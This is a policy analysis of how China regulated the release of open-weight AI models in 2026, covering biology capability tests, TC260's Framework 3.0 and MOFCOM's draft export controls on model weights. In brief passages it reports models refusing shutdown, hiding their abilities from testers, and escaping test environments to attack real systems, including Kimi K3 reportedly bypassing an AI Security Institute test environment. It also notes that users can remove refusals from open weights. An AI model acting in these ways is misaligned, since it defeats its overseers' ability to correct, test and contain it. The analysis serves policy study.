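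In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had novices attempt laboratory work relevant to virology, some with help from language models and some without. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. According to Marshall and colleagues, the trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from access to the models, although there were signs of a benefit on individual steps.

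So many people in both groups failed to complete the whole process that the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI help. It also used models from mid-2025, about a year before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Even so, if high scores on biology questions translated directly into laboratory success, the group with AI help should have done clearly better. The later experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which models without safeguards helped substantially, may be closer to the situation with open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals.

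There is fairly strong evidence that leading Chinese open models can answer hard questions about dangerous pathogens and usually will. The evidence that they could help someone make a weapon is much weaker. No trial described here shows that a novice could use one to produce a pathogen, but none is large enough to rule it out.

### What a release rule could measure

A Chinese rule that made weight release depend on biological capability would have to choose among these measurements, and each has drawbacks.

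Question scores are cheap and quick to obtain, but it is hard to decide what score should trigger a requirement for government approval. If the State Council required approval for every model that beat the experts' 31% on the pathogen test, the rule would cover all 13 models that Reflection AI tested, the weakest of which scored 48.3%, and therefore nearly every leading open model. If the limit were 60%, GLM-5.2 would be just above it and three other Chinese models exactly at it, so a single question could decide whether a company needed approval.

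A minimum refusal rate would be easier for developers to meet. Z.ai could train GLM-5.2 to refuse more of SecureBio's questions without removing any knowledge from the weights. This would make a hosted service safer, but on a downloaded model it would mainly deter people who lacked the skill to alter the model or did not look for an altered copy. A rule based on refusals would therefore also need a test with the refusals removed.

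Trials with people come closest to measuring the harm that a rule would aim to prevent, but Marshall and colleagues describe them as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. The field also moves quickly. Hong and colleagues published results on mid-2025 models in February 2026, when newer ones were already available. Reflection AI was already testing GLM-5.3 five months after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A regulator that waited for a full laboratory trial before each release would delay most releases until they no longer mattered commercially.

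A workable rule would probably combine these tests. A high question score could trigger a closer examination, including tests with the refusals removed, but would not count as proof of danger. The authority could reserve trials with people for the few models that still caused concern.

### Biological AI models need other tests

All the scores above come from general language models, and the same methods do not work well for biological AI models. A protein model often doesn't hold conversations in which it could refuse a request, so a refusal rate would be meaningless. A virology exam wouldn't measure its ability.

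Marshall and colleagues point to two other approaches. The first is a risk index from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the American research organisation RAND. It rates biological tools by their capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technical maturity. The second is ABLE, a benchmark that tests how well language models can operate protein design tools. This matters for Chinese open models because a general model and a specialised tool might be more dangerous together than either seemed alone.

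The risk index includes accessibility, so publishing weights would count directly against a model, whatever safeguards the developer had described. An assessor could also check whether the developer had left data on dangerous pathogens out of training. For a protein model, leaving out that data may be the nearest equivalent to a language model's refusal. A regulator would therefore need separate tests for protein models and language models, even if it wanted a single rule on releasing weights.

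### What Chinese developers and institutes publish

Most of the figures above come from American organisations. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 with claims about its coding ability, but CAISI found that the company had published no results on the model's cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking by attackers, or safeguards. Anyone deciding whether to download the model would have had to rely on outsiders for that information. This example alone does not show how common such omissions are among Chinese developers.

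Chinese institutions can test models for biological risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assesses advanced models in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks. It drew on a risk framework that the laboratory had written with Concordia AI.

DeepSeek went further by commissioning Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 independently. Concordia AI published its work on 25 November 2026, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). That article is mainly about the release policy DeepSeek announced in December and gives none of the results. It is evidence that DeepSeek was willing to have an outsider examine a model, but not of what the model can do in biology. Because DeepSeek chose the assessor, it also matters whether the company could influence the tests or withhold the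 findings.

A bad test result published weeks or months after an open model comes out can do little more than warn users and influence the next release. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. If the "0813" in the DeepSeek model's name refers to 13 August, Concordia AI's assessment appeared more than three months after that version.

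## Open source endorsed and limits discussed, January to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, two of the models with the highest biology scores. In the same months, President Xi Jinping urged an international audience to encourage open source, while MOFCOM reportedly talked privately with AI companies about restricting foreign access to their best models. TC260 began drafting rules on the release of open models and issued a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. By the end of September, none of this had produced a binding limit on releasing model weights.

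### MOFCOM's meetings with AI companies

Reuters reported in July 2026, shortly before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had led meetings with developers of some of China's most advanced language models about limiting foreign access. Its sources were three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The companies reportedly included Alibaba and ByteDance, whose best models were closed, and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was by some measures the best open model in the world. Webster quotes the main passages of the Reuters report in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

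Two of the three people said the participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, "both closed-source and more open versions". Two said the scope was still under discussion and the limits might cover only future models. Reuters could not say whether or when the limits would take effect.

Any limit on an open model would have to apply before release. According to Webster, a company could either train some limits into the model or keep its most advanced version private. Withholding the best version would do more against a determined attacker, although a weaker version might still contain a lot of information about pathogens.

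The reported limits do not appear to be aimed mainly at biological misuse. They concerned foreign access, although a person in China could misuse a model just as easily. They also singled out the most advanced models, although a small, less advanced model trained on virus genomes could also be dangerous. This is weak evidence about motive, however, because MOFCOM regulates trade and would probably discuss foreign access whatever the underlying concern.

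Webster suggests watching for two signs of official pressure. Developers that used to publish their best models might start keeping them closed, or open models might appear with government-required limits. Such signs are easy to misread. Earlier in the year, Alibaba kept its top model proprietary for the first time, and some observers, including Webster, wondered whether other companies would follow. Then DeepSeek published V4 in April, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai also released open models, which suggested that Alibaba had made a business decision.

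### Open source at the World AI Conference

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. The UN secretary-general attended. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes WAICO as a way for China to spread its AI abroad, starting with the largest collection of open-weight models in the world.

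Developers in other countries were already building on that collection. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March as Japan's largest model with some government funding, and people discovered from its configuration files that it was based on DeepSeek V3. Another Japanese model with government funding, from the company Abeja, is based on Alibaba's Qwen, and so is Singapore's main national model, Sea-Lion.

These cases show what China would give up by restricting weights. They also show that a model's contents can spread under another name. If DeepSeek V3 had contained dangerous information about a virus, Rakuten's model might have contained it too, and a regulator who looked only for DeepSeek's name would have missed it.

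Homeland Security Newswire notes that open weights let Chinese models be used abroad without an export licence. This is true in practice, although the catch-all clause in China's export law could be read to require a licence for a model with known weapons uses. The article also points out that an organisation able to distribute a resource can ration it. WAICO's members might one day get access to models that other countries cannot get. Such a limit would depend on who the recipient was, not on biological risk.

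Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on the day of the signing. According to The Wire China (2026), a magazine about Chinese business, within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched ranking for front-end coding, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5. On 17 July Xi told the conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and also warned about how fast AI is advancing.

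The warning does not seem to have qualified the endorsement, which Homeland Security Newswire describes as unconditional. A speech creates no duties for developers, but this one matters inside the government, because a ministry that wanted to restrict open models would now have to explain how the restriction fitted with what the president said.

The NDRC and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI the same day. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarises its eight areas, including data, computing power, applications, training people and open source. The departments encourage countries to build international open-source communities together and create a global ecosystem that is "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed".

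Homeland Security Newswire reports that the planning ministry also tied open-source sharing to compliance systems. The 2025 *Global AI Governance Action Plan* had already called for such a system. In open-source software, compliance usually means obeying licence terms and checking components for known flaws. Officials could extend it to biological tests before release, and "well-governed" is vague enough to allow that. But a cooperation plan addressed to other countries cannot require a Chinese developer to run such a test or to withhold a model that fails.

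### TC260's rules on release and reuse

TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, began drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Unlike the committee's standard for chatbots, these rules would cover the publication of model weights.

Release and reuse call for different rules. In the earlier example, a Shanghai laboratory publishes a model and a Hangzhou company turns it into a chatbot. Rules on reuse could require the Hangzhou company to record which model it started from and check that model for hidden backdoors. Such rules would help honest companies, but someone adapting the model to work on a pathogen would not follow them. Only rules on release could affect that person's access, by requiring the Shanghai laboratory to take certain steps before it uploads anything.

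Release rules might not cover biology either. They could be limited to licences, documentation or malware in the model files, or they could require developers to test a model with its refusals removed and keep it private if it gives too much help with dangerous viruses.

Even a strict test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would bind every developer only if it were part of a mandatory standard. The Standardization Law reserves mandatory standards for purposes such as protecting health, safety and national security, which would cover such a test. The government is also willing to use mandatory standards for advanced AI. It has begun drafting one on the safety of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the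 first of its kind in the world.

The agent standard concerns running systems that an operator can restrict or stop, so it would not itself solve the problem of open weights. It is mainly useful as a precedent, because it shows that officials will draft binding technical rules for a risk that has only recently become serious.

### What is new in Framework 3.0

TC260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in Chinese and English on 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The CAC again guided the work, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary, counts 26 research institutes, universities and companies among the contributors.

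The biggest change in version 3.0 is its treatment of agents and robots. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says version 1.0 dealt with risks in the technology and its applications, and version 2.0 added wider effects such as those on employment. In version 3.0, TC260 gave agents and robots their own headings and added a separate framework for managing agents. OhmyNews compares that framework to personnel management because each agent gets an identity, limited powers and a formal exit, and needs human approval for risky actions.

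In the preface, TC260 names three dangers that had grown over the previous year. AI has made cyberattacks more automated and easier to carry out on a large scale. As AI systems become more closely connected to the physical world, software faults can now cause harm there. AI has also begun to improve itself, and TC260 wants people to watch whether its progress will become too fast for humans to control. A box later in the text describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems.

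Neither the preface nor the five governing principles mentions biological weapons. The omission reflects what TC260 considered new in 2026 and does not show that it had dropped its concern about weapons misuse from versions 1.0 and 2.0. In one passage before the principles, TC260 calls for research into shared rules for "catastrophic risks" from AI, which could easily include an engineered pandemic, and in another it calls for prompt action on risks to human survival. TC260 also describes innovation as the first priority, so these passages are not an argument for slowing releases.

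### Open and closed models side by side

Section 2.1.1(b) has the clearest statement on open models. In it, TC260 discusses unreliable safety mechanisms and compares the weaknesses of open and closed models.

| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the safety mechanism | The company that made the model | Whoever holds a copy |
| Weaknesses TC260 names | Unclear rules; outsiders struggle to audit them; users cannot adjust them; poor judgement of context | Users may remove, weaken or bypass the mechanism; nobody can update or repair every copy |

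In version 2.0, according to passages quoted by Sheehan and Singer, TC260 warned that open models could spread defects and that criminals could train "malicious models". In version 3.0, it said the underlying problem is that developers lose control over both the safeguards and later repairs. Any argument for keeping a biologically dangerous model private would start from this loss of control.

TC260 does not draw that conclusion here and presents the weaknesses of open and closed models as comparable, as if a company were choosing between two imperfect products. Closed models do have the faults it lists. In SecureBio's tests, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed poor judgement about context by refusing harmless questions. But the weaknesses of open models are more serious when a model could help someone make a pathogen, because a company can correct an overcautious closed model but not an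 attacker's copy of an open one.

TC260 criticizes closed models because users cannot adjust their safety mechanisms, and open models because users can remove them. These two weaknesses are also hard to separate, because the access to weights that would let a hospital adjust a model to discuss toxins with doctors would also let someone else make it discuss them with anyone. No developer can publish weights that permit only the hospital's change, so TC260 would eventually have to decide for which models the freedom to adjust is worth the danger.

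TC260 notes that knowledge and sensitive information from training stay hidden in a model's parameters and may leak if the model has not "forgotten" them. Its concern here is leaks of data and personal information, but the point also applies to dangerous biology, because a model stores a virology procedure in the same way as a telephone number.

### Grading, testing and advice to developers

Version 3.0 keeps version 2.0's three factors for grading risk, so a specialised biological model with few users could still receive a low grade. OhmyNews reports a plan for detailed rules for each industry, which could correct this.

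TC260 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that give companies some room to make mistakes. According to OhmyNews, these would have entry requirements for each sector and conditions for exempting companies from liability. A sandbox suits a hosted medical chatbot because the regulator can stop the trial if something goes wrong, but publishing a model's weights would end that supervision. Specialists could still use a sandbox before release to test a model on dangerous biology.

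The safety guidelines follow the life of an AI system, an approach that SESEC had already described in version 2.0. They cover four stages:

1. developing models and algorithms
2. building and deploying applications
3. operating them
4. using them

Publishing weights falls between the first two stages and has no stage of its own. At that point, a developer has finished the model but may never build an application with it. TC260 does, however, treat model developers, service providers and users as separate parties with their own responsibilities. China's binding rules on chatbots cover only service providers, so a future rule on weights could start from TC260's wider division.

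央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, explaining the Framework. He acknowledged that China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Without guardrail tests, an authority could hardly decide whether a model was safe to publish.

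In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators make spot checks. These checks can continue after a hosted service launches, but all three would have to be complete before an open model is uploaded. The report also says companies should build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, but a developer cannot withdraw open weights after releasing them.

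Wen says version 3.0 is not mandatory but may guide regulators, and that it calls for stronger safety management in the open-source ecosystem. He adds that companies can win users' trust by following it. That may persuade a company selling chatbots to banks, but it gives less reason for caution to a start-up whose users choose a free model for its performance.

### How the 2026 measures fare against the four conditions

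The table covers the main developments up to the end of September. TC260's drafting project comes closest to meeting the second condition, because it is the only one of these developments that deals directly with how developers publish models.

| Measure | Binds? | Applies to weight release? | Biological trigger? | Can stop or condition release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits reportedly discussed at MOFCOM | No, only under discussion | Possibly, for the most advanced open models | No, the reported test was how advanced a model was | Possibly, if adopted |
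| Xi's speech and the NDRC-led plan | Not on developers | Only as encouragement | No reported one | No |
| TC260's rules on open models | No, drafting had only begun | Yes, by their reported subject | Not settled | Depends on the final text and its legal status |
| Mandatory standard on agent safety | Not while in draft | No, its subject is agents | No reported one | Not for weights |
| Framework 3.0 | No, guidance | It names the weaknesses of open models | None in the comparison of open and closed models | No |

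The result for the Framework would be the same regardless of its wording on weapons, because even explicit advice to keep biologically dangerous models private would not have bound developers. Informal pressure from MOFCOM would also fail the first condition, since outsiders could not distinguish its effects from those of a business decision like Alibaba's.

### Why China had not limited open releases

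Webster argues in Transpacifica that the government already has the power to limit open releases. He takes the absence of limits as a sign that officials did not consider the security risks serious enough to require blocking releases.

Webster is largely right about the power, since MOFCOM could use temporary export controls against most open releases, though not purely domestic ones. Chinese companies have also held products back before. According to The Standard, they delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products after the rules took effect. Moonshot AI, by contrast, published Kimi K3 in the same month that Reuters reported on MOFCOM's meetings. This supports Webster's reading, although the 2023 rules were largely about controlling what chatbots say, which has always mattered more to Chinese regulators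 than weapons misuse.

An official could believe that open models make a biological attack more likely and still leave them alone because they bring China customers and influence. Webster claims only that officials were not worried enough to block releases, which does not imply that they thought the risk was small. Officials also could not easily have dismissed a limit as pointless on the grounds that users would switch to other countries' models, since Chinese companies, as Webster notes, supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models at the time.

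Ministries may also have disagreed. Homeland Security Newswire writes that Beijing did not speak "with one voice" on open models. The NDRC steers investment and wants technology to spread, while MOFCOM decides what may leave the country. A limit that needed both to agree could have stalled even if one was very worried. But the public record shows different priorities more clearly than it shows a dispute, and ministries with different jobs would issue different documents even if they agreed.

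The evidence better supports the view that officials were more worried about other dangers. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to improve their ability to block improper behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Later that month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that on 15 September the foreign ministry cited Framework 3.0 while calling for safeguards to stop AI "from getting out of control".

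None of these statements concerns biology, and the worry about cyberattacks does not by itself justify limits on open weights. Restricting Chinese models would not protect China from Mythos, and it could hurt defenders, who can run an open model on their own machines and adapt it. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July because more restricted American models were less useful. But open models can also cause problems. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3 had bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

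Timing also weakens Webster's inference. In October, MOFCOM and MOST proposed export controls on certain advanced models, so the government may have been preparing limits during the months when none were visible. The absence of limits in July is therefore reasonable evidence that officials saw no emergency, but poor evidence of what they intended to do next. It is weakest as evidence about biology, since even a strict limit might have had another purpose. A rule covering a small protein model able to redesign a virus would point to concern about biological weapons, whereas one covering only the strongest general models would be equally consistent with worries about competition or cyberattack.

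## The draft export controls on AI models, October 2026

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries, MOFCOM and MOST, proposed export controls on the weights of large AI models. The controls would apply to models based on their training compute, size or place in global rankings. The ministries also proposed to ban exports of some techniques for modifying pathogens and of AI that generates malicious code. They do not appear to have proposed controls on AI that designs pathogens. They promised automatic licences to companies that publish their models.

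### The technology export catalogue

The proposal, Announcement 48 of 2026, would add 40 entries to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. In an official Q&A on the draft, MOFCOM said that Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets it draw up and revise the catalogue with other departments, as it has done several times since 2001. The catalogue is separate from the dual-use list under the Export Control Law, though MOFCOM runs both.

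Companies may not export anything on the prohibited list. Exporting a restricted technology takes two steps, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025). Before signing a contract, the exporter applies to the provincial commerce department, and science officials review the technology. If they approve, the exporter signs the contract and then applies for the licence. Companies rarely obtained such licences, according to the commentary, partly because they found it hard to tell which technologies the entries covered. A new entry may therefore change less than its wording implies.

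The catalogue already covered some AI technology. In 2020 the ministries restricted exports of AI interfaces and personalised recommendation technology, which drew wide attention because of ByteDance's possible sale of TikTok, according to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026). The 2026 draft covers much more of how companies build and deliver models.

| Field | Proposed entries | Examples of proposed bans | Examples of proposed restrictions |
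|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 23 | AI that generates and mutates malicious code; large models trained on China's "core data" | Core technology of leading large models; AI that helps find software flaws |
| Biomedicine | 5 | Some techniques for modifying pathogens; ownership of proprietary cell and gene therapy platforms | Methods of finding new targets for cell and gene therapies |
| Solar power | 12 | Production technology for perovskite cells | Engineering for very large polysilicon lines |

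Of the 40 entries, 14 would be bans and 26 restrictions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six bans and 17 restrictions on AI. MOFCOM said it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and major companies beforehand, which fits the private meetings Reuters reported in July.

### The duty to register

The duty to register exports of the 40 technologies, in force since 16 October, will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters register on a MOFCOM website, and the duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, lists four situations that require registration:

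- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of the technology
- any other situation that MOFCOM specifies, for example by notice

Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is in the catalogue. They must report details of both parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a reporting requirement, and suggests that the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

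MOFCOM described the purpose of registration as learning about demand for exports and guarding against risks. Registration is not a request for permission, and MOFCOM mentioned no power to refuse it. Officials would learn little about biological danger from the information collected, since the published list of details includes no test results or safeguards.

The duty to register also applies to the technologies the ministries want to ban. Until the new catalogue takes effect, a laboratory that wants to export one of the listed methods for modifying pathogens only has to register under this announcement, although it may still need a licence under the dual-use rules.

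### Which large models need a licence

The main entry on large models covers what the ministries call core technology. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code and model design. It also includes methods for training models more efficiently and running them faster. A company could therefore need a licence to sell its training code abroad even if it kept the finished model in China.

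The entry applies to a model that meets any one of three tests:

1. The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters (in effect, weights).
3. Its abilities are at a leading global level, which a note to the entry defines as a place in the global top ten.

ChinaTalk traces the first figure to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and notes that California's AI safety law SB 53 also uses it. This threshold had no immediate effect on Chinese companies. As of 20 October 2026, the Chinese models trained with the most computing had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk.

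The size test covers more Chinese models because many of their developers are short of computing power and therefore often use a design called mixture of experts. A model with this design has a very large number of parameters but uses only a small share of them for each piece of text, so it can be large without needing proportionally more computing power to train. Even so, ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none, though ChinaTalk expected their next releases to exceed that size.

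Developers also choose how many parameters a model has, so a company could avoid the rule by staying just below 2 trillion. The ranking test would catch some of these models. It relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing bodies and large industrial platforms, which may rank models by overall performance, specialised abilities, number of requests worldwide, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

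ChinaTalk points out that the ministries did not name a ranking body, that rankings often disagree, and that a top-ten place on a single narrow measure might be enough. Because safety is one of the measures, a developer could make its model subject to the controls by making it one of the ten safest in the world. Rankings also change every few weeks. A model might be eleventh when its developer uploads it and ninth a month later, or the reverse, so the final rule would need to set a date for the comparison.

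### Training data as a separate ground for control

Some descriptions of the draft make it sound as if every model is controlled according to its training data. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), for example, the researcher Zhao Qiuyan describes "core large models" as prohibited and "important large models" as restricted. "Core" and "important" are official grades of data, and core data is the more sensitive.

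Jincheng Tongda & Neal read the draft's data entries as grounds for control separate from the other tests. The ministries would ban exports of large models trained on China's core data and restrict exports of those trained on its important data, even if the models were not especially big or capable. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence even if it had never been trained on such data.

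The exceptions confirm this reading. A model trained on important data is not controlled on that ground if the data are lawfully available to the public. The same applies if important data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data, the data do not substantially improve its ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that neither exception exempts a model from the tests of computing, size and rank.

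The data entries could matter for biology because a Chinese laboratory might train a model on unpublished genomes of dangerous viruses. The draft leaves open whether such genomes would count as important data. According to Mondaq's 2026 commentary, authorities have defined important data in detail for only some industries, most fully for carmaking.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

The State Council's regulations on technology trade define exporting technology as transferring it out of China through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A free public upload does not fit this definition well, because the developer has no customer, investor or partner, so companies could have argued that the catalogue did not apply to open releases.

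MOFCOM appears to have rejected that argument. It listed open-sourcing AI technology among the "technology exports" that would receive automatic licences, and a release would need no licence if it were not an export. The registration form, as ChinaTalk describes it, also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which would fit a public upload. The South Korean outlet OhmyNews also reads the draft as treating the release of a new model as an export.

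Companies' behaviour after the announcement supports this reading. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The report is not conclusive because it does not separate registrations for open releases from those for licensing, but it suggests that developers who wanted to publish weights thought it wise to register first.

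The ministries proposed to exclude AI technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so no one would need a licence to send published weights abroad. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to rush to release large models before the catalogue becomes final. The exclusion would cover only what a developer has published, so its private training code and checkpoints would stay under control.

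The licence for a first release would be "automatic", meaning that officials would issue it on filing, whereas an ordinary licence gives them a chance to examine the technology and refuse. MOFCOM said that open releases could "basically" go ahead as soon as the company reported them. "Basically" leaves some room for exceptions, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the promise until the ministries publish the final rules. Still, nothing MOFCOM said suggests that it planned to examine a model's capabilities in biology before issuing the licence.

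Advance notice could be useful in an emergency. Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law also lets MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology that is not in the catalogue. If officials learned from a filing that a company was about to publish a dangerous biological model, they could try to use this power before the release. They would have to act quickly and already know what the model could do, because the filing would probably not include that information.

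The draft treats private transfers less favourably. A company that installs a controlled model abroad would need a licence, which would be automatic if the company uses its own overseas cloud servers or faces similarly manageable risks. The controls would not cover hosted services or "lightweight" versions that run on users' own devices. The ministries have not defined "lightweight", and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to assume that any compressed model qualifies. For biology, the compression may matter less than what information about pathogens the smaller model retains.

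### Three models under the draft

The table shows how the draft would apply to Kimi K3, to a hypothetical general model with 1.9 trillion parameters, and to a hypothetical biological AI model with 7 billion parameters that a university has trained on pathogen genomes. The hypothetical general model is assumed to have used about as much computing as the largest Chinese models of October 2026.

| Ground for control | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | General model (1.9 trillion) | Biological model (7 billion) |
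|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 training operations | No | No | No |
| 2 trillion parameters | Yes | No | No |
| Global top ten | Probably | Depends on the rankings | Only if a specialist ranking counts |
| Core or important data | Depends on its training data | Depends on its training data | Possible for unpublished genomes |
| Pathogen technology | No | No | Doubtful |

Kimi K3 clearly meets the size test, and it topped a well-known coding ranking when it came out. But Moonshot AI published its weights in July 2026, so the draft would not restrict further copies. Another Chinese company that retrained Kimi K3 would probably need to file for an automatic licence to release the result, because the new weights would not yet be public and the model would still have 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI would need an ordinary licence to sell its unpublished training code to a foreign customer.

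The 1.9-trillion-parameter model falls outside the entry unless it ranks in a global top ten. A strong biology score might put it there, since the ministries included specialised abilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, also below 2 trillion parameters, came first on the virology test that Reflection AI ran. But officials might not accept a competing developer's results as a mainstream ranking. Even if they did, the model would be controlled because it outscored others, whether or not it could help someone make a weapon. An eleventh-ranked model could be as dangerous as the top ten and still not be controlled.

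The biological model is far too small for the first two tests. Its 7 billion parameters are 0.35% of the size threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training computing at six operations for each parameter and each unit of training data, such as one letter of a genome:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of data

With a trillion units of data, the model would need about 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/2,400 of the 10^26 computing threshold. The university would need about 2,400 trillion units of data to reach it. No plausible change to these figures would bring such a model up to the threshold.

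The ranking test might cover the university's model if officials accepted a league table of protein or genome models, but they would first have to decide that a 7-billion-parameter model counts as a "large model". They would have to decide the same thing before applying the data test. If they then classed the university's unpublished genomes as important data, the model's export would be restricted, and if they classed them as core data, it would be banned. A second university could avoid the restriction on important data by training a model on similar genomes from a public database, even if its model was just as good at redesigning a virus.

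Even under a restriction, the university could still publish the model, because the promise of automatic licences for open releases applies to AI technology in general. Only a ban would prevent publication. The draft's main tests are therefore least likely to cover the model that most directly raises concern about biological weapons.

### Cyberattacks and pathogens

The ministries addressed cyber misuse of AI specifically. They proposed to ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code and of some AI for network attacks. They also proposed to restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, tools that defenders also use. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that MOFCOM's reason was that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire such technology and threaten China and humanity in general.

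The same argument would apply to AI that helps design a more contagious virus. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk both discuss the draft's sensitive uses of AI at some length, but neither describes an entry for such AI. MOFCOM divides the AI entries into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and mentions biology only in connection with biomedicine. A developer may thus gain a legal reason to limit its model's cyber abilities before release, but not its biological ones.

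The reach of the cyber ban is less certain. Nearly every capable general model can write some malicious code, and banning them all would contradict the promise to license open releases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a technology's actual functions and intended use as well as its technical scores. Under that approach, the ban would more readily cover a tool built for attacks than a general chatbot that could help with one. An entry on biological design written the same way might cover a specialised virus-design tool but not Kimi K3.

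The ministries did address laboratory work on pathogens. According to National Law Review, the entry on pathogenic microorganisms would ban exports of technology for specified genetic modifications of pathogens and for directed gain-of-function passaging. In gain-of-function passaging, researchers grow a pathogen through a series of cells or animals and select versions with a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. MOFCOM said the ban was meant to protect human health and national biosecurity.

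The other biomedical entries mostly protect valuable drug technology. They cover platforms for cell therapies, gene therapies and small interfering RNA drugs, which silence genes, and methods of finding new targets for these treatments. The ministries would allow companies to license their platforms abroad as long as they kept ownership in China, but made no such exception for pathogen technology.

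The entry describes work on living pathogens and does not mention software. Passaging in particular is a laboratory procedure, and a model might predict its outcome but cannot carry it out. As with the dual-use list, a regulator could still argue that a model trained to alter a listed virus contains controlled technology.

Officials would probably require no licence, or only an automatic one, for the university's 7-billion-parameter model if they classified it as AI under the catalogue, but they would ban its export if they classified it as pathogen technology. The exclusion for published technology might not prevent that ban, because Announcement 48 states it in the passage on AI and does not repeat it for biomedicine.

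The ministries could settle the matter by adding an entry for AI models that can design or enhance specified pathogens and excluding them from automatic licensing. They would also need a way to test for that ability, which is harder than counting parameters. That difficulty may be why they wrote no such entry, but they accepted vague tests elsewhere, including the undefined rankings for large models.

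### Competing explanations of the draft

MOFCOM presented the controls as routine trade management that targets no country, and listed preventing misuse among their aims. Zhao also calls the AI entries a new way to prevent proliferation. Concern about misuse explains the bans on malicious code and pathogen technology, but it doesn't explain the entry on large models well. A person planning an attack would gain most from weights that anyone can download anonymously, yet exports of these would receive automatic licences. A foreign company buying private weights would usually face a fuller check, even though MOFCOM would know the buyer. If officials had mainly been worried about misuse, they would have been stricter about public uploads.

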